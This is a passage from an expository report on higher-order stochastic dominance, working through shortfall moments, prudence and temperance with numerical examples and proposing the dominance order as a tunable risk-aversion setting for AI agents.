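# Higher-order stochastic dominance as an adjustable risk rule for AI agents

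## Comparing gambles: expected value, risk aversion and the first two orders

Stochastic dominance is a way of ranking options whose outcomes are uncertain. It compares all their possible outcomes and probabilities rather than a single summary such as the average, and it ranks one option above another only if everyone in a broad class of decision-makers would agree. The order of dominance determines the class. First-order dominance requires agreement among all who prefer more to less, second-order dominance only among those who also dislike risk, and higher orders narrow the class further.

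Stochastic dominance entered economics around 1969. Hadar and Russell (1969) set out the first two orders in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Hanoch and Levy arrived at the conditions independently that year, according to *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013). Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, then reached the second order by asking when one gamble is riskier than another with the same average. Statisticians and operations researchers already had versions of these ideas; the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces the earliest use to 1932.

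The question arises for AI because agents carry out complex actions with little supervision. A chatbot mostly supplies information that a person uses to decide, whereas an agent makes the uncertain choice itself. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that developers and users therefore have to get an agent's attitude to risk right.

### Gambles, averages and risk aversion

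A gamble here is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Outcomes are numbers, and higher is better. A sure thing counts as a gamble with only one outcome. The running example is the coin gamble, which gives 0 or 10 with equal probability.

Either of two functions describes a gamble completely. The cumulative distribution function, F(x), gives the probability that the outcome is x or less. For the coin gamble, F is 0 below 0, jumps to ½ at 0, stays there until 10, and is 1 from 10 onwards. The quantile function, Q(q), contains the same information with the axes swapped. If the outcomes are lined up from worst to best, each taking up space in proportion to its probability, Q(q) is the outcome a fraction q of the way along. For the coin gamble, Q is 0 in the bottom half and 10 in the top half.

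The expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so the coin gamble has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. Clatterbuck and colleagues give three bets that almost nobody would treat as interchangeable, even though all three have an expected value of about 4.5. The first is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a lottery with a million balls, one of which wins 5,500,000 while every other ball loses 1.

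Expected utility is the standard way to represent the difference. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number for how much the decision-maker values it, and the expected utility of a gamble X, written E[u(X)], is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, calls expected utility the leading model of economic choice under uncertainty, despite evidence that people systematically depart from it.

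A risk-averse person has a concave utility function u, meaning that each further unit adds no more utility than the unit before it. If u(x) = √x, the coin gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √10, about 1.58, and a sure 5 has a utility of √5, about 2.24, so this person prefers the sure 5 even though the expected values are equal. They would be indifferent between the coin gamble and a sure 2.5, which economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent. For someone with the less curved function u(x) = x^0.9, the certainty equivalent is about 4.63. A person whose utility function is a straight line is risk neutral and ranks gambles by expected value, which is the limiting case of risk aversion.

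Whether u includes a person's attitude to risk is open to interpretation. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant at more than twice dinner at a dull one, and who both put the chance of getting a table at the fashionable one at 50%. Nate tries his luck and Kate books the dull one. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to hold the utilities fixed and treat the attitude to risk as separate, though one could instead say that Kate's utilities differ from Nate's because she values reliability. The definition of dominance works on either reading, since it only needs a curved function of the outcomes to be able to express a risk attitude.

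### The first order

A gamble X dominates a gamble Y at first order when F_X(x) ≤ F_Y(x) for every x, meaning that X is no more likely than Y to yield x or less. Equivalently, Q_X(q) ≥ Q_Y(q) for every q, so X's outcome at each quantile is at least as good as Y's.

A gamble with a half chance of 0 and a half chance of 11 dominates the coin gamble. From 10 up to 11, the coin gamble's cumulative probability is 1, while the new gamble's is still ½. The two are equal everywhere else.

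The definition by agreement is equivalent. X dominates Y at first order exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing u. In the example, the difference in expected utility is ½ × [u(11) − u(10)], which cannot be negative for anyone who prefers more to less, whatever their attitude to risk. MIT's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* give a short argument for the general case. Replacing each outcome of the dominated gamble with the outcome at the same rank in the dominating one never makes the holder worse off, and the result is the dominating gamble. For the converse, suppose a person cares only about ending above some level x*, with a utility of 1 above it and 0 otherwise. That person's expected utility is the probability of exceeding x*. If every such person, whatever their x*, finds X at least as good as Y, then F_X is nowhere higher than F_Y.

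Dominance depends only on the distributions of payoffs, so the gambles need not pay off on the same side of the coin. Suppose the coin gamble pays its 10 on tails and the other pays its 11 on heads. The second gamble still dominates, even though its holder gets 0 when tails comes up and would have got 10 from the coin gamble.

If one gamble first-order dominates another, its expected value is at least as high, 5.5 against 5 in the example. A higher expected value does not guarantee first-order dominance, and Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), also a set of lecture notes, warns against reading the first order as "higher mean". The coin gamble has a higher expected value than a sure 4 but does not dominate it, because the gamble is more likely to end at or below 1.

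### The second order

A sure 5 does not dominate the coin gamble at first order, because at any level from 5 up to just under 10, the sure 5 is certain to be at or below that level, while the coin gamble has only a half chance of being so. A risk-seeker with utility u(x) = x², for example, scores the sure 5 at 25 and the coin gamble at 50. If risk-seekers are excluded, everyone left rates the sure 5 at least as highly as the coin gamble.

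Second-order dominance makes this exact by comparing areas. Let S(t) be the area under F up to a threshold t. X dominates Y at second order when S_X(t) ≤ S_Y(t) for every t. This area equals the average amount by which the gamble falls short of t, counting outcomes above t as no shortfall. With a threshold of 6, the coin gamble falls short by 6 half of the time, so S(6) = 3.

| Threshold t | Coin gamble | Half chance of 0, half of 11 | Sure 5 | Sure 4 |
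|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |

The sure 5 has the smaller area at every threshold strictly between 0 and 10. From 10 onwards both areas are t − 5, because the expected values are equal, so the sure 5 dominates the coin gamble. The half chance of 11 also dominates the coin gamble here, because if one staircase never rises above another, the area beneath it is never larger.

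Agreement again gives the same relation. X dominates Y at second order exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u that is both increasing and concave. The Princeton notes obtain the link by integrating by parts twice. With b as the top of the range of outcomes,

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = u′(b) × [S_Y(b) − S_X(b)] + ∫ u″(w) × [S_X(w) − S_Y(w)] dw.

Here u′ is the slope of the utility function, which is never negative for someone who prefers more to less, and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes, which is never positive for someone who is risk averse. If X has the smaller area everywhere, neither term can be negative, because the first multiplies two non-negative numbers and the integral multiplies two quantities that are zero or below. To prove the converse, Rothschild and Stiglitz use a person whose utility rises at a constant rate up to t and is flat beyond it. This utility function is concave,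 and its expected value is, up to a constant, minus the area S(t). If such a person finds X at least as good for every t, the area condition holds.

Many treatments, including Rothschild and Stiglitz and the Princeton notes, restrict the second order to gambles with equal expected values. With that restriction, second-order dominance can be described in two other, equivalent ways. The dominated gamble is the dominating one plus noise that averages zero whatever the dominating gamble's outcome (the coin gamble is a sure 5 with 5 either added or subtracted). It is also the dominating gamble after a series of shifts of probability from the middle towards both ends. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) uses a broader definition without this restriction, under which a sure 6 also dominates the coin gamble at second order. From here on, second-order dominance has this broader meaning.

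A gamble can have a lower variance (the average squared distance from the mean) than another with the same mean and still not dominate it at the second order. The Princeton notes compare equal chances of 0, 2, 4 and 6 with equal chances of 0.1, 3 and 5.9. Both gambles average 3, and the four-outcome gamble has the lower variance, 5 against about 5.6. Suppose a risk-averse person values each unit up to 3 at 2 and each unit beyond that at 1. The expected utility is 5 for the four-outcome gamble and about 5.03 for the other, so this person prefers the gamble with the higher variance. Neither gamble dominates the other at the second order, because the four-outcome gamble has the smaller area at a threshold of 2 and the larger area at a threshold of 3.

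### Where dominance gives no ranking

Neither first-order nor second-order dominance ranks a sure 4 against the coin gamble. At first order the staircases cross, since the sure 4 is less likely to end at or below 2 but more likely to end at or below 6. At second order the sure 4 has the smaller area up to a threshold of 8, where the areas are equal, and the larger area after that. Risk-averse people disagree about this pair. A person with u(x) = √x takes the sure 4, which has an expected utility of 2 against 1.58 for the coin gamble, while a person with u(x) = x^0.9 takes the coin gamble, with about 3.97 against 3.48 for the sure 4.

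Stochastic dominance is a partial order, which means that it meets three conditions. Every gamble dominates itself; if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z; and two gambles that dominate each other have the same distribution. These conditions don't require every pair of gambles to be ranked. A relation that does rank every pair is called complete, and *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection* (Hart, 2011) describes stochastic dominance as "very partial and far from complete".

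Second-order dominance leaves fewer pairs of gambles unranked than first-order dominance. At first order, a sure amount c dominates the coin gamble only if c is at least 10, and the gamble dominates only if c is 0 or less, so amounts between 0 and 10 are unranked. At second order, the sure amount dominates if c is at least 5, so only amounts between 0 and 5 are unranked. The second order can rank more amounts because it ignores the preferences of risk-seekers.

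An unranked pair is also different from a tie. If the sure 4 and the coin gamble were equally good, then a sure 4.1 should be better than the gamble. But a sure 4.1 is still unranked against the gamble.

Gaps of this sort may be acceptable to an economist describing what a population would agree on, but they are a problem for anything that has to act. An agent might have to choose among a sure 4, a sure 5, the coin gamble and the half chance of 11. Dominance at either order rules out the sure 4, which is worse than the sure 5, and the coin gamble, which is worse than the half chance of 11. It doesn't rank the two remaining options, so the agent has no guidance on which to take.

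*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses first-order dominance to train language models and calls the partial ordering a practical drawback. It instead measures how far one distribution falls short of dominating another, by adding up the quantile gaps that go the wrong way. The sure 4 falls short of dominating the coin gamble by 3 (it is 6 behind in the top half), and the coin gamble falls short of dominating the sure 4 by 2. This shortfall is a useful quantity to push up or down in training, but it would add nothing to expected value as a rule for choosing between two gambles. The difference between the two shortfalls always equals the difference in expected values, here 1, so the gamble with the smaller shortfall is always the one with the higher average.

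Hart completes the order differently, by asking which bets risk-averse people would reject across a range of circumstances. One version matches the Foster–Hart measure of riskiness, which is the level of wealth at which a person with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between taking a bet and refusing it. Suppose the coin gamble costs 4 to play, so that the player gains 6 or loses 4. Its riskiness is 12, and doubling the stakes raises it to 24. Second-order dominance cannot rank these two bets, because the doubled one has both a higher average and a worse loss, but the Foster–Hart measure can. However, it ranks only riskiness, and an agent that always took the less risky bet would keep cutting its stakes towards zero.

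So an agent needs a rule that also counts the upside and can rank every pair of gambles. Expected utility with one fixed utility curve does this, and so does an order-based score, a single number computed from the formula for a given order. Either could settle the choice between the sure 5 and the half chance of 11, but only after somebody had picked the curve or the order. A risk-neutral person and a strongly risk-averse one would choose differently on this pair.

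## How the higher orders work

Second-order dominance left an agent unable to choose between a sure 5 and a 50% chance of 11. The higher orders come from repeating the step that led from the first order to the second. Each repetition ranks some pairs of gambles that the previous order could not, but the pair above remains unranked at every order.

### Integrating again

The second order compares gambles by S(t), the area under the cumulative distribution function F up to a threshold t. The third order uses the area under S, the fourth uses the area under that, and so on. Write S₁ for F and S₂ for S. The rest of the series follows from

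Sₙ(t) = ∫ Sₙ₋₁(s) ds,

where the integral runs over all s up to t. A gamble X dominates a gamble Y at order n when X's Sₙ(t) is no larger than Y's at every threshold t. "Every threshold" includes numbers above the best possible outcome, because from the third order on it is not enough to check the range of possible outcomes, as *Betting on Bets* (2026) points out.

*Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) covers both the usual kind of dominance and an inverse kind, which repeatedly integrates the quantile function instead of the cumulative distribution function. The two kinds agree at orders 1 and 2 but can differ from order 3 onwards. In this report, "order" refers to the usual kind.

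To see what these repeated areas measure, follow a single outcome x that has probability p. Below x it contributes nothing. Above x it adds p to S₁(t), and therefore p(t − x) to S₂(t), p(t − x)²/2 to S₃(t) and p(t − x)³/6 to S₄(t). Each integration raises the power by one and divides by the new power. Summing over all the outcomes gives

Sₙ(t) = E[(t − X)₊ⁿ⁻¹] / (n − 1)!

Here (t − X)₊ is the amount by which the gamble falls short of t, or zero if it doesn't, and (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) proves the formula for general distributions by induction on n.

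The expected value on the right is called a shortfall moment, or lower partial moment. The factorial is the same for both gambles, so comparing their Sₙ is the same as comparing their shortfall moments of power n − 1. Order 2 compares average shortfalls, order 3 average squared shortfalls and order 4 average cubed shortfalls. For the coin gamble at a threshold of 6, these averages are 3, 18 and 108.

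Higher orders give bad outcomes more weight because they raise shortfalls to a higher power. A shortfall of 6 counts twice as much as a shortfall of 3 at order 2, four times as much at order 3 and eight times as much at order 4. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński note that the same formula also defines fractional orders if the gamma function replaces the factorial, so order 2.5 would compare the averages of shortfalls raised to the power 1.5.

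### Earlier rankings carry over

The argument that first-order dominance implies second-order dominance also applies at each later step, so dominance at order n implies dominance at every higher order. Raising the order therefore cannot reverse a ranking. If X dominated Y at one order and Y dominated X at a higher one, X would also dominate Y at the higher order. Their curves at that order would then coincide, so the two gambles would have the same distribution.

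Higher orders also rank some pairs of gambles that lower orders leave unranked. Suppose gamble X gives 0 with probability ¼ and 2 with probability ¾, while gamble Y gives 1 with probability ¾ and 3 with probability ¼. Both have an expected value of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75.

| Threshold t | Average shortfall, X | Average shortfall, Y | Average squared shortfall, X | Average squared shortfall, Y |
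|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.75 | 1.6875 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |

Y has the smaller average shortfall at thresholds between 0 and 1.5, and X has the smaller one between 1.5 and 3, so neither dominates at order 2. Y has the smaller average squared shortfall at every threshold between 0 and 3, because X's advantage above 1.5 doesn't fully offset Y's earlier advantage until the threshold reaches 3. Between 2 and 3, the difference is (3 − t)²/4. From 3 onwards the two are equal, because no outcome exceeds the threshold and the average squared shortfall then depends only on the mean and variance, which X and Y share. Y therefore dominates X at order 3.

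Risk-averse people disagree about this pair. Suppose someone's utility equals the outcome up to 2 and stays at 2 for anything higher. Their expected utility is 1.5 from X and 1.25 from Y, so they prefer X. Someone whose utility is capped at 1 instead gets 0.75 from X and 1 from Y, and prefers Y. Someone with u(x) = √x also prefers Y, by 1.18 to 1.06. Order 3 ranks Y above X, so the group whose agreement it requires cannot include the person with the cap at 2.

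### Who has to agree

The group for order n is everyone whose utility function's first n derivatives alternate in sign: u′ ≥ 0, u″ ≤ 0, u‴ ≥ 0 and so on. Wang and Wu (2025), in *The reference interval in higher-order stochastic dominance*, show that X dominates Y at order n exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every such function. The signs must hold at every outcome level, including those neither gamble can reach.

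One proof extends the argument for the second order, which used people whose utility rises up to a threshold and is flat beyond it. Suppose someone has the utility function u(x) = −(t − x)₊ⁿ⁻¹, so they care only about falling short of t and mind a shortfall in proportion to its (n − 1)th power. Their expected utility is minus the shortfall moment, so X dominates Y at order n exactly when all such people, one for each threshold, agree that X is at least as good as Y. Wang and Wu cite an older theorem that any function in the group is a mixture of these threshold functions with positive weights, before giving their own proof by integration by parts. If X does at least as well as Y on every threshold function, it does at least as well on every mixture of them. Conversely, each threshold function is a limit of smooth functions in the group, so agreement across the whole group implies the condition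 at each threshold.

Denuit and Liu (2013), in *Decreasing higher-order absolute risk aversion and higher-degree stochastic dominance*, list the traits that the first five conditions represent.

| Order | Condition added | Trait added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u′ ≥ 0 | Prefers more to less |
| 2 | u″ ≤ 0 | Risk averse |
| 3 | u‴ ≥ 0 | Prudent |
| 4 | Fourth derivative ≤ 0 | Temperate |
| 5 | Fifth derivative ≥ 0 | Edgy |

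The sign of a third or fourth derivative is hard to judge intuitively. *Putting Risk in its Proper Place* (Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger, 2005) makes conditions on these signs easier to judge by translating them into simple choices about where to bear an added risk.

### Prudence

Suppose a coin toss leaves someone with 2 on heads and 1 on tails. They must also accept a fair bet that wins or loses 1, but they can choose whether it takes place after heads or after tails. A prudent person chooses heads, where they have more.

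This is the choice between X and Y in another form. With the bet on heads, the person ends up with 1 after tails and either 1 or 3 after heads. That gives a ¾ chance of 1 and a ¼ chance of 3, which is Y. With the bet on tails, they end up with 2 after heads and either 0 or 2 after tails, which is X.

Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger measure how much an added bet hurts by the change it makes to expected utility, which they call the utility premium. If ε stands for the fair bet and x for wealth, the premium is

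w(x) = E[u(x + ε)] − u(x).

The utility premium of a fair bet ε at wealth x is E[u(x + ε)] − u(x), which is negative for anyone who is risk averse. With u(x) = √x, an even chance of winning or losing 1 lowers expected utility by about 0.05 at a wealth of 2 and by about 0.29 at a wealth of 1. The slope of the premium with respect to wealth is E[u′(x + ε)] − u′(x). This slope is nonnegative for every fair bet exactly when u′ is convex, which is the condition u‴ ≥ 0. Prudence therefore means that a given fair bet lowers expected utility less as a person gets richer. The economist Miles Kimball named the trait in 1990 and tied it to precautionary saving, in which a prudent person saves more when their future income becomes riskier.

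Prudence and risk aversion are separate traits. The person with the cap at 2 is risk averse but prefers X, so they aren't prudent. It is also possible to be prudent without being risk averse. When two gambles have the same mean and variance, integrating by parts three times removes every term except the one with the third derivative. For this pair,

E[u(Y)] − E[u(X)] = ½ ∫ u‴(t) × D(t) dt,

where D(t) is X's average squared shortfall minus Y's. Since D(t) is never negative, anyone with u‴ ≥ 0 prefers Y. That includes a risk-seeker with u(x) = x³, who gets 7.5 from Y and 6 from X. The economist Steinar Ekern worked out the general version. If two gambles have the same first n − 1 moments (the averages of the outcome, its square, its cube and so on), one of them dominates at order n exactly when everyone whose nth derivative has the required sign prefers it, whatever the signs of their earlier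 derivatives.

For gambles with equal means, order 3 can also be described in terms of absolute risk aversion, the ratio −u″/u′, which measures how strongly someone dislikes small risks. Many economists assume that this ratio falls as people get richer. Denuit and Liu recount a 1978 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Raymond Vickson that order 3 ranks two gambles with the same mean exactly when all risk-averse people with falling absolute risk aversion agree about them. Falling absolute risk aversion is a stricter requirement than prudence, yet the two groups give the same rankings. This is because adding kx to a prudent person's utility function changes the expected utility of both gambles by the same amount, which preserves their ranking, and a large enough k makes the person's absolute risk aversion fall with wealth.

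In *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences*, Ebert and Wiesen (2009) tested 72 people in a laboratory to see how many were prudent. One question, a rescaled version of X and Y, asked people to choose between two lotteries. The first had a ¾ chance of 0 and a ¼ chance of losing 80, and the second had a ¾ chance of losing 40 and a ¼ chance of winning 40.

The two lotteries have equal and opposite skewness, so someone might prefer the second only because they like positive skewness, meaning a long tail of good outcomes. To count as prudent, a person must make the corresponding choice for every fair bet, however lopsided. Ebert and Wiesen therefore also used lopsided bets, such as one that wins 13.3 nine times in ten and loses 120 otherwise. They found that prudence and skewness-seeking do not coincide in practice, and they say that equating the two is like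 equating risk aversion with a dislike of variance.

In the experiment, 65% of choices were prudent. Ebert and Wiesen classified 47% of the participants as prudent and 8% as the opposite, and the rest chose too inconsistently to classify. Prudence was the more common attitude, but a third-order ranking does not reflect the preferences of a fair number of people.

### Temperance and beyond

For temperance, both harms are risks. Suppose someone has 2 and faces two independent fair bets, each of which wins or loses 1. A coin toss decides which bets take place. They can choose to take one bet if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, or to take both bets on the same side of the coin. A temperate person prefers the first option.

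Kept apart, the bets produce equal chances of 1 and 3. Stacked together, they produce a ¾ chance of 2 and a ⅛ chance each of 0 and 4. Both gambles have a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and, because they are symmetric, a skewness of 0. Neither dominates at order 3, because keeping the bets apart gives a smaller average squared shortfall at a threshold of 1 (0 versus 0.125) but a larger one at a threshold of 3 (2 versus 1.875). At order 4, keeping the bets apart dominates. It gives a smaller average cubed shortfall at thresholds of 1 (0 versus 0.125) and 3 (4 versus 4.125), and the two averages are equal from 4 onwards.

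In terms of the utility premium, temperance means that a risk lowers expected utility more when another risk is already present. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger show that this is equivalent to the utility function's fourth derivative never being positive. They also give a reason to doubt that everyone is temperate. Temperance has to hold even when one bet is very large and the other tiny, and many people might then prefer a 50% chance of facing both bets because it leaves a 50% chance of facing no risk.

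In the evidence so far, temperance is the prevailing attitude. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, studied 658 children and adolescents in Germany. They traced each participant's utility curve from a series of choices between sure amounts and 50–50 lotteries. In aggregate, the participants were risk averse, prudent and temperate, like adults in earlier research.

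Schneider and Sutter also found that prudence was strongly related to health behaviour, such as obsessive smartphone use, while risk aversion was not. This supports treating prudence as a separate trait from risk aversion. However, the results on temperance describe the group as a whole, which can be temperate even if many of its members are not.

The fifth order adds edginess, which is again a preference about where to put a harm. Imagine four equally likely situations: no bet, only the first bet, only the second bet, and both bets. A person must attach a sure loss either to the two situations with a single bet or to the other two. An edgy person chooses the situations with a single bet. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger build every later order by the same nesting, and each one matches the sign of one more derivative. The choices soon become too intricate for most people to have firm views about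 them, so it is harder to defend order 7, for example, as something reasonable people would accept on reflection.

### Infinite order

As the order rises without limit, the group narrows to people whose utility functions have derivatives that alternate in sign at every order. This still includes people with u(x) = √x and u(x) = x^0.9, and Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger note that almost all the utility functions economists commonly use have this property.

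It also includes everyone with an exponential utility function, u(x) = −exp(−zx), where z is a positive number. For these people, absolute risk aversion equals z at every level of wealth. They are enough to settle what the whole group thinks. Mostovyi, Sîrbu and Zariphopoulou (2021), in *On the analyticity of the value function in optimal investment*, define infinite-order dominance for outcomes that are never negative. X dominates Y when

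E[exp(−zX)] ≤ E[exp(−zY)] for every z above 0.

The smaller number is the better one, because exp(−zx) falls as the outcome x improves.

Dominance at any finite order implies dominance at infinite order. For every n,

E[exp(−zX)] = ∫ zⁿ exp(−zt) Sₙ(t) dt,

where the integral runs over all thresholds t from 0 upwards. The weights zⁿ exp(−zt) are positive, so if X has the smaller Sₙ at every threshold, it has the smaller exponential average for every z.

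The shortfall formulas also approach an exponential as the order rises. Suppose we set the threshold at t = (n − 1)/z, which rises with the order n, and divide the shortfall by t before raising it to the power n − 1. An outcome x then contributes (1 − zx/(n − 1))₊ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches exp(−zx). With z = 1 and x = 1, the contribution is 0.25 at order 3, about 0.349 at order 11 and about 0.366 at order 101, against a limit of about 0.368. Pinelis (2013), in *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles*, uses the mirror image of this family for quantities where high values are bad, and shows that the corresponding classes of functions shrink steadily as the power rises, including at powers that are not whole numbers.

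Mostovyi and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, agreement among the exponential utilities extends to the rest of the group. They use a theorem by the mathematician Sergei Bernstein. Under this theorem, a function that is never negative and whose derivatives alternate in sign forever, starting with a negative one, is a mixture of exponentials with positive weights. Marginal utility in this group has these properties, so it is such a mixture.

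The pair from the third-order example is quick to check. With q = exp(−z), which lies between 0 and 1, X's exponential average is ¼ + ¾q² and Y's is ¾q + ¼q³. The difference is (1 − q)³/4, which is positive for every z, so Y dominates X at infinite order too. For the two ways of placing the bets in the temperance example, the difference is (1 − q)⁴/8.

Infinite-order dominance leaves room for a wide range of attitudes to risk, not just judging a gamble by its worst outcome. A very high power makes the largest shortfall outweigh all the others only if the threshold stays fixed, and dominance has to hold at every threshold. The range is visible in the certainty equivalents of people with different values of z. For an exponential utility function, the certainty equivalent is −ln(E[exp(−zX)])/z. Its values for the half chance of 11 are as follows.

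| Risk aversion z | Certainty equivalent of the half chance of 11 | Choice against a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.35 | Gamble |
| 0.1 | 4.06 | Sure 5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | Sure 5 |
| 10 | 0.07 | Sure 5 |

The certainty equivalent of the half chance of 11 approaches its expected value, 5.5, as z approaches 0, and its worst outcome, 0, as z grows. Infinite-order dominance requires people with every value of z to agree. Here, people with a low z prefer the half chance of 11 and people with a high z prefer the sure 5, so the pair is unranked at infinite order. It is also unranked at every finite order, because a ranking at any finite order would also hold at infinite order.

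Someone who judged only by the worst outcome would take the sure 5. They would also be indifferent between the coin gamble and the half chance of 11, because both can end at 0. Dominance, however, ranks the half chance of 11 higher at every order.

### A smaller group

Denuit and Liu observe that higher orders can rank more pairs of gambles. This is because fewer people have to agree, but those who remain are not necessarily more cautious. A risk-neutral person has u(x) = x, with a first derivative of 1 and all later derivatives equal to 0, and so meets the condition at every order. So does a slightly risk-averse person with u(x) = x^0.9, who would accept no less than about 4.63 in place of the coin gamble. Light and Perlroth (2026), in *A Characterization of the n-th Degree Bounded Stochastic Dominance*, describe the groups beyond order 3 as including people who are "increasingly risk-averse",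 which is misleading if it suggests that less risk-averse people drop out.

People drop out because of the shape of their utility curve. Moving from order 2 to order 3 removes the person with the cap at 2, who is risk averse but not prudent. Moving from order 3 to order 4 removes someone with u(x) = −(3 − x)₊², who is risk averse and prudent but would rather stack the two bets than keep them apart. Both are at least as cautious as the risk-neutral person, who stays.

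For this reason, the extra rankings do not help with the most basic trade-off between safety and average return. Neither order 2 nor any higher order ranks sure amounts between 0 and 5 against the coin gamble, because the nearly risk-neutral members of the group prefer the gamble to any of these amounts and the extremely risk-averse members prefer the sure amount.

To get a single, more cautious chooser, somebody has to pick one member of the group, for example by fixing one value of z, or one threshold and one power. Light and Perlroth note that a shortfall moment at a single threshold can compare any two gambles, but that the choice of threshold can be somewhat arbitrary.

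## The case for using the order as a risk setting

A shortfall moment at one threshold can rank any two gambles. If the threshold stays fixed and the power rises with the order, the ranking becomes steadily more cautious. The order could then serve as an agent's risk setting, ranging from the average outcome towards the worst case.

The main attraction is simplicity. Expected utility requires someone to specify a whole utility curve. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012), which deals with sequences of choices under uncertainty, notes that it is difficult to choose one utility function for a risk-averse decision-maker "without considerable information". An order is a single number, and the direction of its effect is easy to explain.

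The order is also easy to inspect. A developer can explain order 3 to a user by giving the sure amount that the agent would accept in place of the coin gamble. Anyone who knows the order and the agent's probability estimates can work out which option the agent should have taken and compare it with the one it took. The parameter z of an exponential utility function also runs from the average to the worst case, but its meaning depends on the units. A z of 0.1 for outcomes in dollars is equivalent to a z of 0.001 for the same outcomes in cents, whereas the order is the same in both units.

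Two natural ways to turn the order into a score are to raise shortfalls below a target to a power and to weight outcomes by their rank.

### Shortfalls below a target

For the first score, somebody fixes a target T. At order n the agent takes the gamble with the smallest shortfall moment of power n − 1,

E[(T − X)₊ⁿ⁻¹].

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount c with the same shortfall moment, so

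c = T − (E[(T − X)₊ⁿ⁻¹])^(1/(n−1)).

With a target of 10, the coin gamble falls short by 10 half the time and by nothing otherwise. Order 3 uses the average squared shortfall, which is 50 here. A sure amount with the same squared shortfall is √50, or about 7.07, below the target, so the certainty equivalent is about 2.93.

This agent maximises expected utility with u(x) = −(T − x)₊ⁿ⁻¹. One option dominates another at order n when every utility function in a particular class gives it at least as high an expected utility, and u is in that class. The agent therefore never scores a dominated option above the one that dominates it, at order n or any lower order, but it can score the two equally.

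### The worst of several draws

The second score is a weighted average of the gamble's quantiles. With k = n − 1, the outcome a fraction p of the way from worst to best gets the weight k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and the score is

∫ Q(p) × k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ dp,

where p runs from 0 to 1. At order 2 every outcome counts equally. At order 3 the weight falls in a straight line from 2 at the worst outcome to 0 at the best.

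*Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* shows that, for whole k, the score in this formula is the expected minimum of k independent draws from the gamble. For the lowest draw to land at position p, one draw must land there and the other k − 1 must land above it, which they do with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Any of the k draws could be the lowest. An agent that can simulate its options could estimate the score by running simulations in batches of k and averaging the lowest result from each batch.

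For the coin gamble, the minimum of k draws is 10 only if every draw gives 10, so the score is 10/2ᵏ. The score is already a certainty equivalent, because the minimum of several draws from a sure amount is that amount.

| Order | Certainty equivalent, shortfalls below 10 | Certainty equivalent, rank weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 0.625 |
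| 11 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.07 | Below 0.001 |

Both columns approach 0, the worst outcome, and the scores of other gambles likewise approach their own worst outcomes. In the first score, the largest shortfall outweighs all the others as the power grows, provided that the worst outcome is below the target. In the second, a long enough series of draws almost certainly includes an outcome close to the worst one.

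Neither certainty equivalent rises as the order increases. Adding another draw cannot raise the minimum, and a higher power moves the shortfall average towards the largest shortfall. An agent that turns down a gamble for a sure amount below the target at order 3 will also turn it down at order 4.

The rule becomes cautious only at orders above 2. At order 2, the rank score equals the expected value. If no outcome exceeds the target, the certainty equivalent under the first score does too.

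The agent can also use the rank score to choose between a sure 5 and the half chance of 11, which dominance left unranked. The gamble scores 5.5 at order 2 and 2.75 at order 3, so the agent takes the gamble at order 2 and the sure 5 from order 3 onwards.

### The target is a second setting

The first score needs a target as well as an order, and the target matters just as much. At order 3, the coin gamble's certainty equivalent is 2.93 with a target of 10, 4.19 with a target of 20 and 4.87 with a target of 100. At order 5 with a target of 20, it is 2.93, the same as at order 3 with a target of 10. We therefore can't tell whether an agent at order 5 is more cautious than one at order 3 unless we know both targets.

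Below the target T, the underlying utility function has absolute risk aversion (n − 2)/(T − x) at outcome x, so risk aversion increases with the order n and decreases as the target moves further away. If the target rises without limit while the order stays fixed, the agent approaches risk neutrality.

A drawback of the same formula is that risk aversion rises as outcomes approach the target. At order 3 with a target of 10, an agent with wealth of 1 would give up about 0.06 to avoid a fair bet that wins or loses 1, while an agent with wealth of 9 would give up about 0.41. Economists usually assume the opposite, that risk aversion falls as wealth rises.

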